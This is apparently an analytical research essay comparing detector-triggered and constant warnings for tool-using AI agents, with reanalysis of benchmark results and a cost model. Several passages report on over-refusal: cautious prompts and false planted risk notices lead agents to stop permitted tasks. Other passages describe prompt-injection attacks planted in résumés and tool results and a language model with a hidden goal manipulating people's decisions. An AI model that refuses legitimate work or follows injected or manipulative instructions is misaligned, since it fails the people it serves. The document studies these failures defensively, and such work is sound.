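If the detector-triggered and always-warn arms were independent samples, comparing 33/114 with 46/114 would give a p-value of about 0.07. A paired test would be more suitable. The paper doesn't give the wins and losses for this comparison, but its other p-values narrow them down.

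Each published p-value comparing a warned arm with no warning fits only one combination of wins and losses. The detector-triggered arm must have had 7 wins and 3 losses on Flash, and 5 wins and 2 losses on Pro. The always-warn arm must have had 10 wins and 2 losses on Flash, and 14 wins and 2 losses on Pro.

At most 16 episodes can have been completed with the detector but failed under constant warnings. If agents failed such an episode without warnings, it is one of the detector's 12 wins. If they completed it without warnings, it is one of the always-warn arm's 4 losses. The always-warn arm therefore has between 0 and 16 losses against the detector, and because it is 13 completions ahead, it has between 13 and 29 wins.

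An exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0002 at the first extreme and about 0.07 at the second, and p is below 0.05 whenever the always-warn arm has 12 or fewer losses. The test somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats 114 pairs from 57 tasks as independent, and because the comparison was chosen after the results were known. But in the later rerun, two versions of the constant warning also differed by 13 completions out of 114, and a test that clustered by task gave p = 0.028.

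So the detector probably lost completions on these tasks. The evidence comes mostly from Pro, since four completions on Flash wouldn't be significant under any combination of wins and losses.

The size of the loss is much less certain. Without warnings, Flash completed 17 of the 57 tasks in the rerun, up from 12 in the original study with the same tasks and settings. That change is larger than Flash's margin. The always-warn arm was more stable, with 19 completions on Flash and 24 on Pro. But the rerun didn't include a detector-triggered arm, so the margin still comes from one run per model.

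### The moment of the warning

The matched placebo had the same coverage as the detector-triggered arm and nearly the same number of warnings, but its warnings were delayed. Agents completed 33 episodes with the correct timing and 32 with the delay, a difference of 0.88 points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). Timing therefore does not explain the difference between the detector arm and the constant arm, but this result does not show that timing is irrelevant.

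The interval is compatible with a gain of several points. Neither arm warned the agent on nine of the tasks, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Counting only the 48 covered tasks raises the interval's upper limit from 6.1 to about 7.3 points.

The delay was also short, because the warning arrived with the next result that passed the checks. In ToolMaze, an agent that becomes suspicious one step late can usually still call another tool and finish the task, and the score depends only on whether it finishes. A warning would be worth much less if it came after the agent had sent a payment or deleted a database. The placebo result therefore suggests only that a short delay makes little difference when the agent can still correct its mistake.

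Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, likewise found no advantage in giving reminders only when drift was detected. They had language models without tools play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations and tested ways to keep them in character. One schedule inserted a reminder at three fixed points, and the other inserted it only when ratings showed that the model had drifted. Reminders that repeated the full character description reduced drift by 35% to 38% across the two schedules, and short reminders reduced it by 22% to 27%.

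A third kind of text worked much better: drift fell by 87% when a monitor wrote an instruction about the particular behaviors that had drifted. In that experiment, measuring the model's behavior seems to have been more useful for choosing what to say than for choosing when to say it. However, the fixed schedule always gave three reminders, while the triggered one could give zero to five.

The placebo study also can't show what happens with detectors that inherently warn late. The Outcome Monitors detector checks each result before the agent reads it, so it warns immediately of any fault it catches. Detectors that watch the agent's own behavior have to wait for signs of trouble. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* for a simple failure, in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. They trained probes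 on the internal states of three models and marked the token (word fragment) at which each loop began.

Developers often judge such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. On Mistral 7B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught 99% of the loops. But only 26% of its first alarms came before the loop began, and the median alarm was 108 tokens late. A rule that flagged any response reaching the length limit had an even higher AUROC but never gave an early warning. On the other two models, the probes warned in time for 59% and 66% of loops.

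A detector can also fire too early. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that depart from their task and do something harmful, such as leaking data. It counts a detection as timely if the first alarm comes at the first harmful step or at most three steps later. A detector with 847 rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of those detections were timely, compared with 24% for random timing. More than three-quarters of its alarms went off while the agent was still doing legitimate work. Despite its high coverage, the detector therefore gave a timely alarm in only about 20% of harmful runs.

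Some detectors end up warning almost constantly. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) examined triggers based on a model of an agent's accumulated frustration. On five recorded runs, the modelled frustration built up without recovering, so a trigger meant to mark particular moments stayed on. An experiment with such a detector could show almost no margin over an always-warn arm because the two arms would give nearly the same warnings.

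Late alarms, by contrast, widen the margin. A constant warning has already reached the agent when the fault appears, whereas a slow detector may warn only after the damage is done. The formula still counts such an episode as covered, so it assigns the constant arm's advantage there to *e*. A large *e* may therefore mean that the detector was slow, and a faster detector could recover that part of the margin without catching any more faults.

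## What the constant arm delivers besides a warning

Every warning in the four-arm study came with a list of recovery tools, so the always-warn arm gave agents one at every tool result. After the run, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that agents could not get this information anywhere else. They then repeated the always-warn arm without the list, and nearly all of its advantage over no warning disappeared.

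### The leaked tool names

ToolMaze's files record which tools can replace one another, and the recovery-tool lists come from those files. Agents don't see the files. They see the tools available for their task and a description of each, and none of the benchmark's 270 descriptions names a substitute. The harness leaves unavailable tools off the lists, so agents could already call every tool listed. But without a list, they had to work out which tools could replace one another.

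In the published weather example, one tool's name refers to an "alert card" and the other's to a "forecast chip". Both return the current temperature, but an agent that has only used the first might not think to try the second.

The constant arm warned at every result, so its agents saw a list of substitutes for each tool as they used it, often before anything had gone wrong. Agents in the other warned arms saw only one or two lists per episode, or none if the detector didn't fire.

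To find out how much the lists mattered, Panthi and Abdelfattah went back to the 14 tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had completed with constant warnings but not without. In nine of these wins, the agent first called a substitute that a warning had named. Removing those nine raises the p-value for the constant arm against no warning from 0.004 to 0.45. For V4 Flash, removing the one such win out of ten raises it only from 0.039 to 0.065. By this measure, the leak mattered much more for Pro.

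The two researchers rightly call this exclusion "diagnostic only", because they hadn't planned it before seeing the results and it removes successes while keeping every failure. Pro had 14 wins and 2 losses. Removing any nine wins leaves 5 wins and 2 losses and gives the same p-value of 0.45, even if those nine have nothing to do with the list.

The criterion also doesn't reliably identify which wins the list caused. An agent that called a listed substitute might have found it without help. Another might have ignored the list at first and used it several steps later, and the exclusion would miss that win. So the audit gave good reason to suspect the list, but testing the suspicion required a new experiment.

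### The same warnings without the list

For the follow-up, Panthi and Abdelfattah reran the same 57 tasks with three arms: no warnings, the full constant warning, and a stripped version with the fixed sentence but no list. They wrote down how they would interpret each possible outcome before running it.

| Arm | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 17/57 | 12/57 | 29/114 |
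| Always-warn, full | 19/57 | 24/57 | 43/114 |
| Always-warn, stripped | 14/57 | 16/57 | 30/114 |

Across both models, the stripped warning did 0.88 points better than no warning, a difference of one completion (p = 1.0, 95% interval −6.14 to 7.89). The full warning did 11.40 points better than the stripped one (p = 0.028, interval 2.63 to 20.18) and 12.28 points better than no warning (p = 0.018).

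Agents also received more tool results when they had the list. Every tool result in both constant arms carried a warning, so the number of warnings equals the number of tool results. This was 1,216 with the list and 1,090 without it, a difference of roughly one per episode. That fits the idea that the list led agents to try tools they would otherwise not have used.

The evidence is much stronger for Pro than for Flash. Pro's gain from the full warning replicated almost exactly, as completions rose from 12 to 24 (13 wins, 1 loss, p = 0.0018). Flash had gained eight completions in the original study but gained only two here, from 17 to 19 (p = 0.774), because it did better without warnings than before. Flash completed five more tasks with the full warning than with the stripped one, but three of those five arose because the stripped arm completed fewer tasks than the arm with no warnings. The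 difference between the two versions was significant on Pro (p = 0.039) but not on Flash alone (p = 0.267).

The average for the stripped warning also combines opposite results for Flash and Pro. Flash completed three fewer tasks with the stripped warning than with no warning, and Pro completed four more. These differences could easily be chance. But the interval is consistent with a bare warning helping or hurting by several points, so it is fair to say that the warning had no detectable effect but too strong to say that it had none.

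### Coverage without useful content

Panthi and Abdelfattah attribute part of the constant arm's margin to recall coverage, because the detector gave no warning on nine tasks. This explanation is right only if what the constant arm delivers on those tasks does some good. If it does none, *s* in the margin formula is zero, so the coverage term (1 − *k*)*s* is also zero, however many episodes the detector misses.

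The rerun allows a rough estimate of how much coverage adds. If warnings help equally on silent and covered tasks, the nine silent tasks should account for 15.8% of a constant arm's gain over no warning. That is about 2.2 of the full warning's 14 extra completions and about a sixth of the stripped warning's one extra completion. Even at the top of the stripped warning's confidence interval, coverage would add only about 1.4 completions over 114 episodes.

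So it would be wrong to attribute the margin to "recall coverage alone". A team that did so might spend months raising its detector's recall from 80% to 95% and gain almost no extra completions if its warnings contained nothing the agent could use.

The rerun leaves open whether a bare warning from a detector is useful, because Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list only from the constant arm. A warning attached to every result can't identify the bad one, and without the list it adds little to the system prompt, which already includes the line "Tools may occasionally fail or return unexpected data". But even a fixed sentence from a detector points the agent to a particular result if the harness attaches it only there.

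Two other experiments suggest that targeted warnings can work without a list of substitutes. In the comparison with a simpler detector on 80 tasks, only 12% of that detector's warnings listed more than one tool. Every list begins with the tool that just returned the suspect result, so most of these warnings presumably suggested only a retry. Flash still completed 21 tasks with them and 13 without, a gain of 10 percentage points that falls just short of significance (p = 0.057).

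The other experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles retail orders for a simulated customer. The warnings there included the violated rule, the expected and observed values, and an instruction to verify or recover with the documented tools, but didn't name any tools. When the fault was an impossible order status, the warning raised Flash's completions from 6 out of 50 to 20, with 14 wins and no losses. Pro gained 18 points on the same fault. When the fault was a payment that didn't match the price of the items, Flash completed 35 out of 50 with or without the warning.

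Panthi and Abdelfattah conclude that the recovery tools named in their warnings are the part that has an effect, but only for the ToolMaze controls. The τ-bench results show why this limit matters. Many ToolMaze tasks can be rescued by switching to another tool, so naming that tool is very useful. Where recovery takes some other form, a list of tools may be much less useful than a description of the fault.

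The follow-up also lacked an arm with the list and no warning. Agents given only the names of all substitutes in the system prompt might have done as well as those given the full constant warning, which would make the warning sentence superfluous. Or they might have ignored the names until told to be suspicious, in which case both the list and the warning are needed. The three arms can't distinguish between these possibilities.

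### A description of the fault and advice on what to do

A warning can describe what is wrong and advise what to do about it. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the description separately, in a control on 57 other tasks. Both arms used the detector and attached the recovery-tool list. In one arm, the warning named the tool, the field, and the expected and observed values. In the other, a fixed sentence replaced these details. Agents completed 40 of 114 episodes with the specific warning and 43 with the fixed sentence.

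The difference of −2.63 points has an interval from −11.40 to 6.14, so the details may have helped a little or done some harm. Still, the result makes the always-warn arm easier to defend. A constant warning has to fit sound results as well as faulty ones, so the experimenters had to use the fixed sentence, which doesn't describe a fault. If the specific description had helped by 20 points, the constant arm would have been at a serious disadvantage.

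*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this result. It studied conversations in which a language model with a hidden goal tries to steer a person's decision, such as which job candidate to hire. A second model, the warden, reads the conversation and can send the person private advice. In a study with 120 people, the manipulative model achieved its goal in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. In simulations with other language models in place of people, the rates were 34.7% and 12.3%.

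Wachowiak and colleagues also ran a subset of the simulations with a warden that could send only a fixed notice of risk, with no explanation. The manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could write full messages than when it could send only the notice. The warning's content clearly mattered in those simulations, whereas on ToolMaze agents did no better with a specific warning than with a fixed sentence.

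The two results are compatible because the experimenters removed different things. On ToolMaze, both arms kept the list of tools, so the agent still had advice when the description was removed. The warden in the study with people was instructed to give a brief warning with "one concrete action", and the fixed notice left out both the explanation and the action. In one conversation, an adviser was pushing a fund with a lower expected return, and the warden explained the tactic and told the person to stick to their own calculations. A notice of risk would have left the person to work out what was wrong and what to do. Advice may therefore account for most of the benefit in both settings, but Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test explanations and advice separately, so their result can't confirm this.

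The settings also differ in how obvious the right response is. When a stock price is negative, an agent can probably see what is wrong by looking at the result again, and a detailed description tells it little. Manipulation is spread over several turns of conversation and is harder to point to, so the explanation might matter there even if the advice stayed the same.

The 23 points come only from language models, which followed the warden's advice more closely than people did. The result is therefore weaker evidence about human users than about how AI agents respond to warnings. Wachowiak and colleagues write that they still don't know whether the warden helps people through its mere presence, alerts of any kind, or its specific advice.

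### An "always" arm that rarely acted

A constant arm can also deliver less than its name suggests. In another of the Outcome Monitors controls, "always-verify", the harness was supposed to check every read automatically. Whenever the agent looked something up with a tool that had an available substitute, the harness also called the substitute so that the agent could compare the two answers. This policy needs no detector, and in principle it should expose many silent faults.

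Agents completed 30 of 114 episodes under this policy and 27 without it, a gain of 2.63 percentage points with an interval from −2.63 to 7.89. This result is a poor measure of the value of checking everything, because the harness made only 19 verification reads in the whole experiment. Even if each read fell in a different episode, 95 of the 114 episodes had no extra check, and in those the agent worked exactly as it would have without the policy.

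The result therefore provides very little evidence about constant verification. Panthi and Abdelfattah report the 19 reads alongside the result and note that they designed this control after seeing the outcome of an earlier one. Readers need the count to interpret the result because an always-verify arm, unlike an always-warn arm, applies only to episodes where a tool has a substitute the harness can use.

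### Standing instructions that only one arm receives

Arms can differ before any warning appears. The Outcome Monitors experiments avoided this because the system prompt was the same in every arm and didn't mention the monitor.

In the warden simulations, only the models with a warden had a passage in their system prompt about a "security advisor" who would occasionally send them private notes about the conversation. Reading this passage may make a model suspicious at once and keep it suspicious even if the advisor never sends a note.

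The fall from 34.7% to 12.3% therefore measures the combined effect of the notes and the announcement. When the other party was honest, models with a warden made the right decision 14.8 points less often. Wachowiak and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, but the announcement could also explain some of it. Their comparison between full messages and fixed notices is less likely to have this problem, since both arms had a warden and presumably the same announcement.

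They also tested a standing prompt as an alternative to the warden. It told the model to look out for pressure tactics such as urgency, guilt and flattery, and to ask for verification or decline if it noticed them. The prompt did fairly well, although several wardens did better. It is a kind of constant warning, but it differs from the warden's notes in wording, length and placement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of warning at the right moment.

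The defences in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) raise a similar problem. The attacks hide instructions in a tool result, which the agent then stores and may act on during a later request. One defence adds instructions about reliability to the start of the agent's prompt. A second uses a separate model to monitor tool results and mark unsafe content as untrusted. A third also checks what the agent is about to write to its memory or reusable skills, and blocks unsafe changes.

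One of the first two defences gives general instructions before the task begins, and the other labels particular content during the task. They resemble an always-warn arm and a detector-triggered arm, but a difference in their results could come from the detector, the wording or the position of the text.

An agent may not know what to do with content labeled "untrusted" unless its prompt explains the label. If experimenters add that explanation only to the guarded condition, agents there receive a standing warning in every episode, even when the guard labels nothing. Any benefit of the explanation would then look like a benefit of detection. Conversely, an explanation that makes agents too cautious could make a good detector look bad.

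### A reminder and an alert in different formats

Experiments with people have the same difficulty, and a warning's format can matter as much as its text. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete realistic tasks with the help of an AI agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a résumé led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Each person did three such tasks under one of three kinds of warning.

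The weakest warning was a disclaimer at the start. The second was a small icon and a reminder that accompanied every response from the agent, much like the warning in an always-warn arm. The third was a dialog that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. It stopped the person's work until they acknowledged it.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
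| Reminder on every response | 20.0% |
| Dialog at suspicious output | 25.0% |

Here the triggered warning did better than the constant one, the opposite of the result on ToolMaze. But the dialog differed from the reminder both in appearing only at suspicious moments and in forcing people to stop. People can't overlook a dialog that blocks the screen the way they learn to overlook a small icon. Isolating the effect of the trigger would have required showing the same dialog after every response in the constant arm, and many participants might then have clicked it away without reading.

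The 5-point gap between the reminder and the dialog is also too small to support much of a conclusion. The description of the design gives about 100 people per group, whereas the tables of results give 183, 60 and 60, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size with either set of numbers. The difference between the dialog and the disclaimer is larger. Apparently, 17.2% of people in the dialog group could also describe the attack correctly, compared with 2.7% in the disclaimer group.

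The benefit of the dialog depended on the task. When the agent wrote a cover letter, 6.3% of people who saw the disclaimer noticed a problem, compared with 40% of those who saw the dialog. For web searches, the figures were 9.8% and 50%. The dialog made less difference when people used the agent to compare travel options (7.9% and 15%) or for email (9.3% and 15%). Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A strange spelling in a letter is easy to see, but checking a travel price means searching for it again. If they are right, an interruption helps mainly when people can easily check the result. This is similar to the difference that a list of substitute tools made to agents.

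Warnings also reassured some people. Participants who saw the reminder or the dialog but still missed the attack often reported that their trust in the agent had grown. One said that the alerts had "improved my overall sense of safety". These people took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system and were more willing to rely on it, although it had just deceived them. A reminder on every response may therefore increase trust in some people and suspicion in others, and the average detection rate combines the two effects.

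## What a constant warning costs when nothing is wrong

Both experiments with an always-warn arm used only faulted tasks. Agents fail most of these tasks without warnings, so a warning has more chances to help than to harm. In the four-arm study, agents without warnings completed 26 of 114 episodes, so constant warnings could rescue up to 88 episodes and ruin at most 26. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's separate study of clean tasks, agents without warnings completed 74 of 114, so warnings could rescue at most 40 and ruin up to 74.

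Even a correct warning can do harm where agents usually succeed anyway. On τ-bench, Flash completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without warnings about mismatched payments, but with warnings, nine failures became successes and nine successes became failures. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the detector warned Flash in all 32 faulted episodes. Flash completed 25 with or without warnings, with two changes in each direction. Some of these changes are due to chance, since two runs of the same task can differ. But across their studies, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that warnings added 15 to 28 points where agents without them completed at most 16% of tasks, and no more than 6.3 points where agents completed most tasks anyway.

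### A model of the trade-off

Let *p* be the fault prevalence, *k* the recall coverage, and *f* the share of clean episodes in which the detector gives at least one false warning. Suppose that warnings raise completion by *d* points in the faulted episodes they reach and lower it by *c* points in the clean ones. Compared with no warnings, the average gain per episode is then

detector: *pkd* − (1 − *p*)*fc*

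always-warn: *pd* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This example uses invented values of *d* = 20, *c* = 5, *k* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.12. If every episode has a fault, constant warnings add 20 points and the detector adds 16. If only 5% of episodes have a fault, the detector gains 0.80 points on faulted episodes and loses 0.57 on clean ones, for a net gain of 0.23. Constant warnings gain 1.00 and lose 4.75, for a net loss of 3.75.

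The two policies tie when

*p*(1 − *k*)*d* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*c*.

The left side is the benefit of constant warnings in faulted episodes that the detector misses, and the right side is their harm in clean episodes where the detector gives no warning. With the values above, the two sides are equal at a prevalence of about 0.52.

An operator can also give no warnings. The table shows how the best choice depends on the clean cost, with the other values unchanged.

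| Clean cost *c* (points) | Detector beats no warning above | Always-warn beats no warning above | Always-warn beats detector above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 18% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 33% | 69% |

If *c* is zero, constant warnings win at every prevalence above zero, because they reach more faults with no downside. Better coverage raises the prevalence at which they tie. With *c* = 5, increasing *k* from 0.8 to 0.95 moves the tie from 52% to 81%.

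Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It uses the same *d* for both policies, although constant warnings probably helped Pro even on tasks where the detector had already warned it. It also uses the same *c* for a clean episode whether there was one false warning or ten. And it counts only completed tasks, so it leaves out the time and tokens that agents spend on needless checks.

Using the measured margin of 11.4 points on faulted tasks avoids the first two assumptions. If 5% of episodes are faulted, that margin adds 0.57 points per episode overall. Constant warnings would lose this advantage if they lowered completion on clean tasks by 0.6 points more than the detector did. If 50% of episodes were faulted, the difference on clean tasks would have to reach 11.4 points. So when faults are rare, the choice depends on a clean-task effect of less than a point, which is far too small for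 experiments of this size to detect.

### Treating everyone and treating no one

Medical researchers have a standard method for this kind of comparison. For example, a blood test for deciding which patients get a biopsy is worth using only if it beats both giving everyone a biopsy and giving no one a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced the method, which accounts for the consequences of errors as well as their number.

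The method calculates a net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*.

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. The weight *w* depends on the threshold probability, which is the lowest probability of disease at which treatment seems worthwhile. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold from the profit *P* of treating a sick person and the loss *L* of treating a healthy one. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected profit exceeds the expected loss, which happens when the probability of disease is above *L*/(*L* + *P*). The weight *w* is the odds of disease at that threshold, *L*/*P*.

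Dividing the warning model by *d* gives the same formula, with recall coverage in place of sensitivity, *f* in place of 1 − specificity, and *w* equal to *c*/*d*. In the invented example, *w* is 0.25, so the harm from warning in four clean episodes cancels the gain from warning in one faulted episode. The threshold is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. In the table, always-warn beats no warning when prevalence is above this value.

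An always-warn arm corresponds to treating everyone, and the four-arm study resembles a trial in a ward where every patient is ill. The second term of the formula is then zero, so net benefit equals sensitivity. Treating everyone has a sensitivity of 1, which no test can exceed. On this model, a detector tested only on faulted tasks can at best tie with the constant warning.

In medicine, *w* is usually a matter of judgment, because doctors and patients disagree about how bad a needless treatment is. Decision curves therefore show net benefit over a range of thresholds. With agents, experimenters can measure both *c* and *d* as changes in completion. They still need judgment when some failures are worse than others, for example if the operator would much rather have an unfinished task than a wrong payment.

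### The clean tasks in the Outcome Monitors experiments

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the detector on 57 ToolMaze tasks without faults, using the two DeepSeek models. Agents completed 74 of 114 episodes both with and without the monitor. Adding the monitor raised Flash's completions from 38 to 40 and lowered Pro's from 36 to 34. Five episodes succeeded only with the monitor, and five only without it. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rate runs from −5.26 to 5.26 percentage points.

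The detector gave 16 false warnings, spread over 14 episodes (12.3%). Its audited false-positive rate of 1.39% would give almost the same number, 15.8, over the roughly 1,140 results the agents received (about ten per episode).

The result doesn't show that false warnings are harmless, because the monitor gave no warning in 100 of the 114 clean episodes, and agents there worked just as they would have without it. The study measures the product *fc*, the average harm over all clean episodes, which leaves *c*, the average harm per false warning, very uncertain. Dividing the ends of the interval for *fc* by 0.123, the share of episodes with a warning, gives a range for *c* of roughly −43 to 43 points. The paper doesn't report how many of the ten changed outcomes occurred in the 14 warned episodes. If all five losses and none of the rescues did, *c* would be 36 points, and if all five rescues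 and none of the losses did, it would be −36 points.

Panthi and Abdelfattah did not run an always-warn arm on clean tasks. It would have given about 1,140 false warnings, compared with the detector's 16, and nobody can predict the effect of constant warnings from the effect of those 16.

The paper does say how common faults would have to be for the detector to help overall. Using the unfavourable ends of both intervals, it puts the break-even prevalence at about 0.32. It doesn't show the calculation, but the endpoints reproduce the figure. In the main experiment, the smallest gain inside the interval was 11.25 points, and on clean tasks the largest loss was 5.26. The two balance when

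11.25*p* = 5.26(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 5.26/16.51, or 0.32.

This figure is pessimistic, since both estimates would have to be wrong in the unfavourable direction at once. At the central estimates, a gain of 17 points and no loss on clean tasks, the detector helps at any prevalence. But at a prevalence of 5%, the endpoints range from a loss of 4.4 points per episode to a gain of 6.2, and nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty in the clean study's estimate.

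An interval one-tenth as wide would require about a hundred times as many independent episodes. The clean study cost $2.37 at list prices, so the larger one would cost about $240. Finding enough tasks would be harder, because ToolMaze has only 400 and repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

### A detector that warns too often

The simpler detector in the Outcome Monitors experiments, which uses only the tools' published formats, falls between the usual detector and a constant warning. On the 80 faulted tasks, it gave about 50% more warnings than the usual detector, and Flash completed 21 tasks instead of 25. On these tasks alone, it seems a little worse but still respectable, especially since it needs no clean runs to learn from.

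On clean tasks, however, the difference is probably much larger. In an early audit, a detector of this kind flagged 18% of sound results, about 13 times the usual detector's rate. If false warnings were independent, 86% of clean episodes with ten results would have at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the detector stayed silent in 15 of the 80 faulted episodes, which also contained many sound results it could have flagged. But even at 80%, the detector would be almost a constant warning on clean tasks.

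With the invented values of *c* and *d* and a prevalence of 5%, a detector that warned in 81% of faulted episodes and 80% of clean ones would lose about 3 points per episode, while the usual detector would gain about 0.25. The two covered almost the same number of faulted tasks (65 and 67 out of 80), so a test without clean tasks would not show the main reason to prefer the usual detector.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested the simpler detector on clean tasks, which is the closest they came to testing constant warnings there, and report no measured harm (p = 0.375). They don't give the counts, but an exact McNemar test gives that p-value when four outcomes change in one direction and one in the other. If so few outcomes changed, the result can't rule out a harm of several points.

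### False warnings that stop an agent

An agent can also respond to a false warning by refusing to act. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) measured this with 51 tasks in which an attacker had planted a false notice of risk in a document or record. Since nothing was wrong, the agent should have carried on, after checking if necessary. Xiao counted the tasks that an agent completed without the notice but not with it.

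Each model ran the tasks with its original prompt and with a cautious prompt that told it to look for any sign of risk before acting and to stop and report if it found one.

| Model | Stopped by false notice, original prompt | Stopped by false notice, cautious prompt | Clean tasks completed, original prompt | Clean tasks completed, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
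| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |

The last two columns give the closest estimate in these experiments of how much a constant warning alone lowers scores. With standing caution, scores were 8 points lower for DeepSeek, 17 points lower for GPT-5.4 and no lower for Gemini. The two drops are imprecise because they amount to about four and nine tasks, with one run per task. A paragraph in the system prompt also differs from a sentence on every tool result. Still, the results count against the assumption that constant caution doesn't lower performance.

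Testing constant caution only on clean tasks with no false warnings isn't enough, as Gemini's results show. The cautious prompt did Gemini no measurable harm on those tasks, but it made false notices almost nine times as likely to stop it. In the terms of the model, a standing instruction can raise the detector's *c*, so an operator who combines general caution in the prompt with a detector that sometimes gives false alarms could lose more tasks than with either alone.

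The planted notices probably do more damage than the Outcome Monitors warnings would. They were instructions to stop, whereas the fixed sentence in Outcome Monitors is an instruction to verify the result. Many of Xiao's tasks also ended in a consequential action, such as publishing a document. The instruction to verify may make a large difference. On 15 document tasks, Xiao labelled the sources by trustworthiness and told agents to check a warning against official records or the content itself before giving up. DeepSeek and Gemini completed every task despite the false notice, and GPT-5.4 completed 73%, compared with between 13% and 33% for the three models under the cautious prompt. A false warning may therefore do little harm when the agent has something reliable to check it against.

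The wording of a warning may also matter. On seven tasks with a real legal restriction, DeepSeek always held back when the notice was worded as a warning and never when it stated the same restriction as plain facts. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction, but the pattern was inconsistent on publishing tasks. If agents react partly to alarming words, a strongly worded constant warning could do more harm on clean tasks than a mild one, without identifying faults any better.

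### When faults are rare

Nobody has measured how often silent faults occur in the real use of agents, but one of the Outcome Monitors tests gives a rough idea. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector learned rules from some responses by 427 public tools, then flagged 0.80% of a separate set of recorded responses from the same tools. Some of the flagged responses contained real failures, including error messages in responses that the tools had marked as successful.

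Unexpected error fields turned up about 69 times in 34,300 checks, or 0.2%. If these were all faults and occurred independently, an episode with ten tool results would contain one about 2% of the time. This is a rough guess, since the two researchers didn't check every flag and the rules miss many kinds of fault. If prevalence is around 2%, constant warnings would lose 4.5 points per episode under the invented values, and even the detector would lose about 0.3.

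Tests of other detectors also tend to include far too many faults. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or anomalies in records of agent behavior. In the test sets that mixed good and bad records, the share of bad records ranged from 16% to 86%, and none of the evaluations varied this share.

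The effect on precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, can be dramatic. If a detector flags a share TPR of the attacked sessions and a share FPR of the others, its precision at prevalence *p* is

*p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR).

One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions and 19.2% of sessions without an attack. Half the sessions in their test set were attacked, so about 80% of its alarms were correct. If only 2% of sessions were attacked, the same rates would produce about 12 false alarms for every true one, and only 7.6% of alarms would be correct, despite the detector's AUROC of 0.879.

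A constant alarm has a TPR and an FPR of one, so its precision equals the prevalence, which is 50% in the balanced test and 2% in the realistic one. The detector's precision is 1.6 times that of the constant alarm in the balanced test and 3.8 times in the realistic one, where attacks are rare. Balanced tests therefore make the detector look more useful than it is, and they also make the constant alarm's precision look closer to the detector's.

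The same formula applies to Outcome Monitors at the level of episodes. If 2% of episodes contained a fault, then with 84% coverage and false warnings in 12.3% of clean episodes, only about one in eight warned episodes would contain a fault. As with a constant warning, the detector's value in real use would then depend heavily on how agents respond to false warnings.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of clean tasks. Abbasi and colleagues included harmless sessions designed to look suspicious, and their detector flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 3.9% if all the harmless sessions were of the suspicious kind and 11.7% if all were ordinary. In their setting, alarms go to a human analyst after the session ends, so a false alarm wastes the analyst's time but can't distract the agent. The error rates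 still apply to a system that warns the agent, but the consequences of each error would be different.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors of prompt injection on ordinary tool outputs. To be sure that the outputs were harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two benchmarks without a language model or an attack. False-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. These are some of the results for AgentDojo, where the tasks averaged 3.5 outputs:

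| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% |

JasperLS is effectively an always-warn policy. PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with near-certainty. In Liu's setting, the system drops a flagged output or stops the task, so a false alarm makes the whole task fail. A system that only attached a warning would have the same *f* but presumably a much smaller *c*.

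Tests on other kinds of text can miss a high false-alarm rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the tool outputs from τ-bench. The detectors' ranking by false alarms was fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, so a clean test on one set of tools gives some guidance about another. The format of the input can also matter a great deal. When Liu specified that the input was a tool result, the false-positive rate of a detector called Sheltron on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A detector that seems no better than a constant warning may be receiving its input in the wrong format.

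### Do agents stop listening?

Zhong and colleagues worried that people who must approve every tool call will stop reading the requests. If agents likewise discount a warning they have already seen nine times, constant warnings might do little harm on clean tasks but would also help less on faulted ones.

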